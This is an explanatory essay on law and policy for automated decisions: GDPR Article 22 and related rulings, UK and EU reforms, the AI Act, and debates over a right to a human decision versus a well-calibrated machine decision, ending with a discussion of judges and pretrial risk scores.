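The ban, in Article 22 of the GDPR, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess things such as a person's reliability or performance at work. A fixed rule, like the one that refused Ruth, the school kitchen worker in the earlier example, counts as automated processing even if the software does not learn from data.

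The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. Turning down a loan or cutting off a driver's income is similarly significant, while choosing which shoe advertisement to show someone usually is not.

Even then, the GDPR permits the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. European regulators interpret "necessary" strictly in their guidelines, so an operator cannot rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work. Uber therefore could not rely on it merely because it had contracts with its drivers.

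An operator that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

Other articles require the operator to tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Uber's second breach was of Article 13, which requires the operator to provide this information when it collects the data.

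None of these steps involves checking how often the system is wrong. In connection with Article 22, the GDPR comes closest to this in recital 71, an explanatory passage, not binding by itself, which says that operators should use suitable statistical methods, correct the factors that lead to inaccuracies and prevent discriminatory effects. The binding articles require accurate personal data, fair processing and an impact assessment for risky uses, so regulators can punish some faults in a system without relying on Article 22. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data in childcare benefits, including in a model that selected applications for closer checks.

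### Two rulings that extended the rule

Many automated decisions involve two organisations, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It described its method in general terms but would not reveal how much weight it gave each factor, which it called a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision to refuse the loan.

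The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the lender could say that it did not know how the score worked, and the agency, which did know, would not have to explain it to the applicant. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

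This matters for system-level correction because a lender can depart from a bad score for one applicant, but only the agency can change the calculation for all its customers. The ruling puts legal pressure on the agency to find a lawful basis for the score and explain it, but a well-explained score can still be inaccurate.

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result could be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much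 the person may see.

Such an explanation might have exposed the fault in Ruth's case. If the agency had been required to tell her that she would have qualified had her December wages arrived four days later, she or a caseworker would probably have seen that the program was counting paydays. But only Ruth would have received the explanation, and Article 22 would not have required the agency to look for her colleagues.

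### What counts as a human decision

An operator can avoid the ban by involving a person in the decision, so the effect of Article 22 depends on how much that person must do. In the invented example below, a ride platform's software flags 10,000 drivers a year for fraud, of whom 2,000 are innocent. Reviewers cost €40 an hour. A quick check takes three minutes and clears 5% of the innocent drivers, while a careful review takes 30 minutes and clears 50%. The platform could also fix the software by adding road closures to its map, which would prevent 1,500 of the false flags. For simplicity, reviewers never clear a driver who cheated, and none of the ban's three exceptions applies.

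| What the platform does | Innocent drivers suspended | Yearly cost of review | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | €0 | Yes |
| Quick check | 1,900 | €20,000 | Only if the check is not meaningful |
| Careful review | 1,000 | €200,000 | No |
| Repair | 500 | €0 | Yes |
| Repair and careful review | 250 | €170,000 | No |

Repairing the automated system protects more innocent drivers than careful human review does, but the platform would still be breaking the law. A quick human check might make the platform compliant, even though it helps almost nobody.

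A demanding standard for review can also give the platform more reason to repair its software. The repair saves only €3,000 a year in reviewers' time if regulators accept the quick check, but €30,000 if they insist on careful review, because each false flag then costs the platform €20. However, the platform could also save money by flagging fewer drivers overall, including fewer who cheat. These results depend heavily on the assumed 5% and 50%, and research on judges who use risk scores gives a better idea of what reviewers do in practice.

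According to the European regulators' guidelines, a decision still falls under Article 22 if a person routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result. The guidelines' requirements for the reviewer resemble those of Britain's ICO and Colorado's act.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who takes an active part in each decision, from a person "on the loop", who supervises and steps in only when necessary. A supervisor on the loop leaves most cases unexamined, which is why the ICO rejects spot checks.

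Dutch judges have already applied the standard to Uber. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that the company's staff had taken part in dismissing several drivers for suspected fraud. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers needed two rounds of litigation to establish this. The ban is easy to enforce because it is simple, and it would lose much of that simplicity if a regulator had to examine thousands of human reviews for signs of real thought.

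Adding a real reviewer can also weaken the affected person's rights. The right to contest a decision under Article 22 and the duty to explain its logic, which the Dun & Bradstreet ruling strengthened, both apply to automated decisions. If a reviewer spends half an hour on a driver's file and wrongly accepts the fraud flag, the driver may have a weaker claim to an explanation than if the software had acted alone. The SCHUFA ruling limits this problem when a company relies heavily on another company's score. It is less clear how far the same reasoning applies when the score and the reviewer come from the same company.

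### Britain's looser rule and the duty to inquire

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which permit most significant automated decisions with safeguards. Article 22's three exceptions now matter much less there, because Article 22B keeps tight restrictions only for decisions that use sensitive data.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and operators must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced it. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about when involvement is meaningful. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* highlighted this power before the law passed. A broad definition of meaningful involvement would let more operators avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer. Operators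 have less reason to add one in Britain than in the EU, though, because solely automated decisions are usually lawful in Britain.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considers the present law too weak. In September 2026 it concluded that merely having a human in the loop was not enough, and that reviewers must be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers also need permission and enough time to act on their judgement. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a government department but wrote in a personal capacity.

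The committee also recommends prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and due diligence by everyone who designs, develops or deploys them, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026). In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find the risks. Spence also argues for producer liability. The government's two-month deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

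English public law may already require some of this from public bodies. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside to go ahead with a plan to replace its selective grammar schools. He doubted that the newly elected council could select pupils in time, since teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then the highest court, found the order unlawful because he had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

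The Tameside duty comes from this case and requires officials to gather the information they need to answer the legal question before them. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an official who relies on an AI recommendation must also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more the decision depends on the recommendation, the more the official needs to know. Huq points out that Article 22C's safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. The Tameside duty would fill part of that gap.

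Suppose a caseworker relies on a fraud score to stop Ruth's rent assistance. The caseworker could not learn whether the score works by reading her file carefully. The agency must have compared past scores with what investigators later found, and checked that the results hold for people with irregular wages. If judges adopted Huq's argument, an agency without such evidence would risk losing in court whenever a decision depended heavily on the score. A single challenge could then push the agency to validate the whole system, which ordinary human review does not do.

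The duty is weaker than it appears, because courts mostly let the authority decide what to investigate and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because officials who rely heavily on a system need information about its reliability to decide rationally. The duty also binds only public authorities, and courts can enforce it only if somebody brings a case.

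English judges have applied a related duty to software. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds, and an officer checked each match before acting. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality, because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the training data secret. The court did not accept the officer's check as a substitute for investigating bias. This precedent covers only discrimination, so it would not have helped with an error like Ruth's, which affected everyone paid early.

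### The AI Act's duties for the whole system

A second EU law, the AI Act of 2024, puts more weight on how well the system works. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to hire or dismiss workers, judge their performance, assess credit or decide on public benefits. The Act would cover a model that flags drivers for fraud and leads to their removal, but not a program that only carries out rules written by people. The software that refused Ruth would therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR but not the AI Act.

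Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must manage risks, test the system and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which it states in the instructions. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop its output. After release, the provider must keep collecting data on how the system performs. If the provider has reason to think the system does not comply with the Act, it must correct, withdraw or disable the system immediately and tell the operators that use it.

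The operator must follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor its operation. If the operator finds that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. A platform that builds its own software has the duties of both provider and operator.

In the ride platform example, the Act would give the engineers a reason to compare flagged trips with road closures, which Article 22 does not. But it sets no maximum error rate, and a provider could argue that 2,000 false flags in 10,000 were appropriate for detecting fraud. Providers must take corrective action only when the system fails to meet the Act's requirements, and an individual mistake is not enough. Providers of employment and credit systems also mostly assess their own compliance, which raises the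 same difficulty as Colorado's impact assessments. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €20 million or 4% for breaking Article 22.

Privacy law makes it harder to test for bias. An operator cannot easily check whether its software wrongly flags more drivers from one ethnic group unless it knows the drivers' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The AI Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider must limit access to the sensitive data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once the bias is corrected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to operators and to AI systems outside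 the high-risk category. This would help operators, who see the results in use, to look for errors, but more companies would hold information that could be used to discriminate.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Businesses had argued that the technical standards they needed were not ready. Until the duties apply, operators will face penalties under Europe's specific rules on automated decisions more readily for leaving humans out of a decision than for using software that is often wrong.

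Platform work is partly an exception. Besides requiring a person to decide on suspensions, the platform work directive can require a platform to change its system after an individual error. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems on workers at least every two years. If a review shows that a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or offer compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, such as changing the software or no longer using it. One weakness is that this duty of prevention may apply only if a mistaken suspension infringed a worker's rights.

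### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The present article gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new wording would instead allow such decisions in those three situations. Under it, an operator could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

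The second change matters more. Under the regulators' present reading, the ride platform would struggle to show that it had to suspend drivers by software alone when reviewers could do the job for €200,000 a year. Under the proposal, it could rely on software alone even if reviewers were available, but it would still have to show that it needed the suspensions to perform its contracts with drivers. It would also have to give drivers information, human intervention on request and a chance to contest the decision. For many contracts, the EU would move from human review before a decision to something like Britain's review afterwards.

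The change could help people if operators spent the money they saved on better software. In the example, a platform that repaired its software and used no reviewers would suspend 500 innocent drivers, half as many as with careful review alone. But the proposed wording doesn't require a platform to make that repair in order to automate the decision, so the platform could instead drop the reviewers, keep the faulty map and suspend 2,000 innocent drivers.

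The Council, which represents member states' governments, settled its position on 21 October 2026. Article 22 will change only if the Council and the European Parliament approve the same text. Even if they adopt the Commission's wording, the platform work directive would still require a person to decide on suspensions like those in the Uber case. The looser rule would matter more to applicants for loans, insurance or phone contracts, who have no equivalent protection.

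## The proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision

The arguments over Article 22 concern when a person must take part in a decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq argued against a general right to a human decision and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

In Huq's sense, a well-calibrated tool at least avoids flawed training data and meets the common performance standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. This is more than the statistical sense of calibration, which requires only that predicted frequencies match actual ones. If 20% of applicants were ineligible, an agency could achieve that match by assigning every applicant a 20% chance of being ineligible, but the score would be useless for telling which applicants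 were eligible.

Huq writes about decisions that governments, not companies, make in large numbers and with good records of past outcomes, such as those about benefits and bail. He points out that people choose every system's goal and training data, so no decision is fully automated. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person steps in after the software has classified someone, or replaces the software.

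### Four grounds for the right

Huq disputes the simplest argument for human decisions, which is that they are more accurate. He argues that where people and software can do the same task, software often produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. He adds that US constitutional law requires a process with an acceptable overall error rate, not a correct result in every case. He takes seriously the possibility that software's errors fall more heavily on one racial group, but human errors can be just as unequally distributed and more frequent.

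Much of Huq's evidence comes from criminal justice. In two studies, predictions became less accurate when probation officers overrode a risk tool. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies found wider racial gaps. This evidence is weaker for benefits decisions, because a probation officer predicts what somebody will do, while Ruth's caseworker only has to establish what she earned. And as Huq acknowledges, wider differences between judges do not prove that more sentences were wrong.

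A second reason for human review is that people want to take part and give their side. Huq retells data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into it. Huq finds the case troubling but doubts that a right to human review is the answer. He argues that if the software ignores a relevant fact, the agency should add that fact for everyone, and that case-by-case review may delay the repair and use up money for testing. He also argues that where the law sets a fixed rule, new reasons from the applicant seldom matter, because the rule already determines which facts count.

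That last point does not apply to Taylor or Ruth, because neither wanted an exception to the rule. The software had the facts wrong in Taylor's case and misread them in Ruth's. A fixed rule makes such errors easier to catch because a reviewer knows which documents to check.

The third ground is that software judges people by what others like them have done. Huq answers that human judgement also relies on generalisations, as any prediction must. He thinks the objection is stronger when the state blames somebody for a past act. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who sees that it is blue has evidence about the screen at that moment, while an absent owner who assumes it is blue has only the odds. If the state punished people on the odds alone, obeying the law would not protect them, so the punishment would not deter. Huq thinks this problem affects few government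 systems, since most make predictions. He also thinks deterrence is the state's concern, not the individual's.

This seems too quick for fraud detection, which involves claims about the past. In the earlier ride platform example, 80% of flagged drivers had cheated. An innocent driver who loses a week's income because most drivers with similar trips were cheating has a complaint that doesn't depend on deterrence. A better model would flag fewer innocent drivers, but those it still flagged would have the same complaint.

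Finally, human decisions may have wider social benefits. Requiring human involvement slows the use of state power, which may be valuable if the power is to kill by drone. It may also stop officials from trusting machines too much, limit the power of organisations that hold a lot of data, and leave room for the law to develop. Huq sympathises with several of these aims but doubts that individuals acting separately could achieve them by invoking a right. He prefers direct measures such as frequent audits or breaking up concentrated power.

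### How appeals can add errors

Huq's most distinctive argument starts from the uneven pattern of appeals described earlier. If many people who appeal have weak cases, the reviewer hears both true and false stories and cannot always tell them apart.

For example, system A in the earlier table refuses 260 applicants, 80 of them wrongly. Suppose a reviewer reverses 75% of the appealed refusals that were wrong and, by mistake, 25% of those that were right.

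| Who appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of both groups | 12 | 9 | 3 fewer |
| 40% of the wrongly refused, 20% of the rightly refused | 24 | 9 | 15 fewer |
| 20% of the wrongly refused, 40% of the rightly refused | 12 | 18 | 6 more |

The argument becomes stronger as the software improves. System B refuses 140 people, 20 of them wrongly. If 20% of those wrongly refused and 20% of those correctly refused appeal, the reviewer corrects three errors and makes six new ones. When both groups appeal at the same rate, appeals to this reviewer create more errors than they correct if fewer than one in four refusals is wrong.

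However, the table treats a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally bad. Even in the last row, appeals do more good than harm if a wrong refusal is more than one and a half times as harmful as a wrong payment, which is plausible when a refusal can make someone lose their home. Huq warns that wrong reversals can also do harm, since money paid by mistake could have gone to somebody in need, and a mistaken release on bail could lead to a violent crime.

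The result also depends heavily on the reviewer's 25% error rate. If payslips settle most cases and the reviewer wrongly reverses only 5% of correct refusals, appeals in the last row fix 12 errors and add about four. Huq's argument is therefore more persuasive when reviewers have to judge character or future behaviour than when they can look up the answer. An agency could also pick refusals for review at random, so that the cases reviewed don't depend on who appeals. Huq concedes that individual reviews may help diagnose faults in the system.

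Money can also determine who faces the software. *Analog Privilege* (Levesque, 2024) describes child welfare systems that flag poor families for possible mistreatment when they seek mental health care through Medicaid, while families who pay for private therapy do not appear in the data. An audit limited to families in the data could miss this difference. Levesque argues more broadly that elites can often deal with people when others have to deal with machines. Rejecting a general right to a human decision would leave this advantage with people who can pay for it.

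### Where Huq would keep machines out

Huq rules out software decisions where past data are missing or misleading, or where nothing measurable captures what the decision is about. If no good measure of job performance exists, for instance, an employer should not use software to evaluate its staff. He also excludes decisions with a moral element and questions of cause and effect, though he thought in 2020 that the limit on causal questions might disappear within a decade.

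The last exclusion is large because many legal questions call for some moral judgement, such as whether an excuse was reasonable or a penalty fair. Under Huq's test, Australian officials, rather than software, should have decided whether to cancel income support once the law made that decision discretionary. Huq and the defenders of human decisions therefore disagree mainly about decisions that apply settled criteria or make predictions.

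### Enforcing a right to a good system

Americans mostly enforce constitutional rights through individual lawsuits, which suit a wrongful act by one official better than a design choice that affects thousands of people. Huq's companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, therefore proposes combining regulation in advance with group litigation afterwards. In his essay for Psyche, he prefers a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to individual lawsuits. Either would examine the error rate and who bears the errors, and the designer would be asked to justify its choices against the best technology available.

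Ruth and her colleagues would be well suited to a joint claim, since one line of code caused all their refusals. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that replacing many human decision-makers with one algorithm creates common points of failure like this one, which help courts hear claims together. But AI can also treat each person differently, which makes a joint claim harder. If Ruth's agency used a language model that assessed each applicant's letter separately, 400 people might struggle to show that they had suffered the same wrong.

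The proposed standard needs refinement. "Common standards of industry performance" would protect nobody in an industry where every product is poor. Comparison with the best available technology is more demanding, but it does not define how many errors are too many. The EU's AI Act has the same weakness. Claimants would also need test results that only the operator may have, or that the operator may have avoided producing.

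The right also offers little to people who suffer an error in a good system. Huq says that a mistake alone does not establish a legal or moral wrong, and that what matters is whether the system was flawed. System B might well pass an audit and still refuse 20 people who are entitled to the benefit. If a clerk's typing error caused one of those refusals, the model may not need fixing, and the applicant needs somebody to correct the file.

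### Rights to automation and to better decisions

Huq sets a standard for the machines that a government chooses to use, whereas Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, would sometimes require the government to use them. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, where it outperforms people. Under this proposal, the law would even prohibit human intervention in some circumstances.

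She complains that lawmakers dwell on the risks of AI without asking how people perform at the same task. She would compare people and machines on how well they perform, how many people they can serve, how readily they can be explained, how easily others can trace their failures, how much they can improve and who is liable. Aviation already has rules of the kind she wants. Airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments meet accuracy requirements and the autopilot is on.

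An aircraft's altitude is easy to measure, though, whereas a benefits agency may never learn that it turned away somebody who qualified. Suppose Ruth's agency had to automate because its software was right in 90% of cases and its caseworkers in 88%. The software could still refuse everyone paid early in December, a group that caseworkers would have recognised. Lobel's comparison includes how easily failures can be traced, so it need not depend on average accuracy alone, but she doesn't explain how to weigh the factors.

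Automation has a clearer advantage when it saves people from applying. Lobel cites Colleen Chien's proposal that states use software to clear the criminal records of people who qualify, without making them file paperwork. A similar duty could help after an agency corrects a faulty system. Once Ruth's agency had fixed its program, the law could require it to run the new version on every old refusal, without waiting for anyone to appeal.

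In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's argument. He defends a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He thinks people may one day demand machine decisions, especially where human officials are brusque or take years. As evidence that people can like automated processes, he cites eBay's automated dispute-resolution tool. Customers who have used it are more inclined to use the site again than those who have never had a dispute.

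But eBay has a reason to build a tool its customers like because they can shop elsewhere, while Ruth cannot take her application to another agency. A right to the better decision also requires a fair comparison of people and software, and somebody has to decide who makes it. Coglianese calls for thorough testing, validation and repeated audits, but the general right does not settle whether people or software should decide until the results are in.

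### Who must prove that oversight works

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, would leave decisions with people until an agency has evidence for doing otherwise. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green finds that none of the three approaches is supported by good evidence.

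People tend to follow bad automated advice and reject good automated advice. London police, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. But staff who used a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors, and people use advice better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. In 2020, Huq saw no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning. The later research that Green cites makes the concern more credible and also weakens the case for human review.

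Green's second criticism is that oversight helps institutions avoid blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the vendors, not the investigators, had chosen the system. Huq's right would direct attention to the system too, but Green also wants to hold the people who chose it accountable.

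He suggests dividing decisions between people and software as follows.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people |

Where people "mostly" make the decision, Green would allow software to assist only if rigorous research shows that it helps. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. It would test how well people decide with the software, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does for surveillance technology. Green would also ban some uses outright, such as facial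 recognition by police, because greater accuracy would not make them just.

This would catch some faults before they hurt anyone, which neither appeals nor lawsuits do. But it could let a poor human process continue without any proof that it works. Public approval can also go wrong. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which, under community pressure, gave up an effective model for finding defective water pipes. An agency could reduce the first problem by measuring its caseworkers' errors the same way it measures the software's, which would show whether waiting for proof was doing harm.

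Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, take no side on whether people or machines should decide. They criticise lawmakers for listing the strengths of each and assuming that a combination will have them all, when in practice it can have the weaknesses of both. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff mistakenly uncovered the reactor core after an instrument showed an open valve as closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core. Blaming the staff would not have fixed the instruments. A caseworker who sees Ruth's monthly total but not the dates of her wages has a similar problem.

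They propose regulating people and machines together as one system, as governments do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and stating what the person is for. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, justifying the outcome, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. The role determines what the person needs. To correct errors, Ruth's reviewer needs her payslips and the power to reverse the refusal. To slow down a wave of benefit cuts, the same official might need a daily limit on approvals.

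The list also reveals a gap in Huq's argument. His strongest evidence shows that people are bad at correcting errors, but a reviewer who is no more accurate than the software might still be useful in another role. Huq would ask whether that benefit was worth the extra mistakes.

### What a better model cannot supply

The debate continues partly because people use one name for several rights. *The right to human decision*, from 2026, distinguishes the rights to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of machine decisions, and to exclude machines from certain kinds of decision. The African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States are among those that have endorsed some version. Lawyers also debate whether such a right is emerging in international human rights law, as the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*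 discusses.

Huq's argument about who appeals applies to the first two forms, because both depend on individuals coming forward, but not to excluding machines from a whole class of decisions, which Huq himself supports for moral judgements. The 2026 paper raises a different difficulty, that joint decisions by people and AI are blurring the distinction on which all three forms depend.

Defenders of human decisions often appeal to dignity. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that people should keep the final say, or at least a power of review, over matters such as credit, health care, employment and criminal justice. It adds that no algorithmic decision is free of value judgements. Germany's constitutional court applied a strong idea of dignity in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the military to shoot down hijacked aircraft, on the ground that the law treated the people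 on board as objects. On this view, a person can be wronged by the way a decision is made even if the decision is correct, so greater accuracy does not meet the objection.

Huq finds the concept of dignity vague and doubts that human officials always respect it. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a stranger assess their failings, and may prefer an impersonal system. He also suspects that the next generation will find the wish for human contact odd. These points show that a human decision does not guarantee dignity, but they do not justify denying a human decision to somebody who wants one. If people's preferences differ, a right to opt out would suit them better than imposing either method on everyone.

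The value of being heard is partly separate from dignity. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links the chance to speak to an official with greater obedience to the law afterwards, although others have challenged the evidence. The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan argues on moral grounds, regardless of such effects, that the law can claim people's allegiance only if it lets them take part as responsible, equal citizens. Huq is unconvinced by Allan's argument but admits he may not have a complete response.

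Better software could meet some of this need by requesting Ruth's payslips, processing her letter and changing the decision. If she wants an official to understand how the refusal affected her, software cannot provide that. An agency could have a caseworker listen and explain while software made the decision, but Ruth might reasonably see no point in talking to someone with no power to help.

Mercy is even harder to provide by improving the model. Suppose Ruth really did earn $12 above the limit because she covered a shift for a sick colleague. The refusal would be correct, and greater accuracy would not change it. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. But people can still have a right to ask for it, just as prisoners with no right to a pardon can petition somebody who has the power to grant one. A legislature could add a hardship exception for software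 to apply, but some applicants would have reasons that nobody had foreseen. However, officials may show mercy unevenly, as the research on federal sentencing suggests.

A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but a person must still answer for those it makes. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron trace the legitimacy of government agencies to public faith in their expertise. An agency that buys a model its staff do not understand has less of that expertise. Greater accuracy may make this worse, because staff who rarely need to question the software can lose the ability to do so. Requiring a caseworker's final approval does not help if the caseworker had no say in choosing or designing the system.

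Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Huq's in *The Right to a Human Decision*, finding that the right "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity. But he wants the law to strengthen human agency before, after and above the decision rather than concentrate on better machines. At Ruth's agency, that could mean tenants who help to set the rules, an appeal after a refusal and a named official who is accountable for the whole system.

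The right to contest may be the hardest to replace. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) starts from 2021 work by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who argue that contesting decisions corrects errors, prevents unjust outcomes and makes decisions more consistent. Huq's objection that appeals may add errors applies to the first of these claims. But challenges can also expose faults that nobody thought to test for, as in Ruth's case. The right to contest therefore helps establish whether a model is well calibrated, and that check is still needed when the model improves.

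*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explaining a model's output does not satisfy the GDPR's right to contest, and it examines which decisions ought to be overturned. "Your income in December was above the limit" would accurately explain Ruth's refusal, but it would not tell her that the software had counted two months' wages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear explanations of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions based on the system's output, so it still applies when a human signs the decision. Even with this right, somebody at the agency has to consider the person's objection and be able to act on it.

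Danielle Citron had already connected individual rights with better systems in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*. She argued that automated systems often deny people notice and any real chance to inspect or challenge a decision, and that humans should make decisions that require discretion. One of her remedies is an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each result, which software can produce more reliably than a busy official. Ruth's audit trail would show two wage payments in one calendar month, and an agency that kept a trail for every applicant could search those trails for the other 400 refusals.

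## Judges and risk scores in decisions on release before trial

Huq and his critics disagree about how often people correct a machine's mistakes and how often they add their own. Some of the best evidence comes from bail decisions, because courts make many of them, the law gives judges a fairly narrow aim, and court records show whether released defendants returned to court. Researchers have used these records to compare judges with algorithms, and one American county ran a randomised trial.

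### The bail decision

After an arrest, a judge or similar official decides whether the person goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. In the United States, the judge may also demand cash bail, a deposit that the defendant can lose by failing to return to court. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. The judge is mainly supposed to consider whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime, not to assess guilt or punish anyone.

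Many courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Over 40 jurisdictions have used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA adds up points for nine factors drawn from the defendant's age, charge and criminal record. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new criminal activity, and a flag for the risk of violence. A local formula then turns these into a recommendation. *Man and machine* notes that most tools of this kind are simple point systems, not machine learning.

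Researchers often use a statistic called the area under the curve to measure how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a defendant who got into trouble after release had a higher score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A review of six pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73, which means that the tools rank such a pair wrongly about three times in ten. That is weak in absolute terms, but it doesn't show whether a judge would do better.

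### What nobody observes

A judge who jails a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released. Suppose a score marks 1,000 defendants as high risk. Judges release 400 of them, and 120 of those, or 30%, miss court or commit a new crime. A researcher estimating what would have happened if the court had released all 1,000 cannot assume the same rate for the other 600, because the judges may have jailed them for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If the true rate for those 600 was 50%, releasing everyone would have led to 420 cases of misconduct rather than the 300 expected at a 30% rate.

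Comparing lenient judges with stricter ones can help solve this problem. Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. In this invented example, two judges each hear 1,000 cases.

| | Released | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| Judge Baker | 900 | 126 | 14% |

Judge Baker releases 100 more people and has 30 more cases of misconduct. If both judges rank defendants in the same order, Judge Adams would have jailed those 100 people, and their misconduct rate is 30%. Judges often disagree about who is risky, though, so some researchers avoid this assumption by plotting the results of many judges and drawing a line through them. Here the misconduct rate rises by two points for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so the line reaches 16% for a judge who releases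 everybody. This 16% is an estimate of the average risk of all defendants, including those whom both judges would jail. The estimate depends on the assumption that the line continues in the same direction beyond the most lenient judge.

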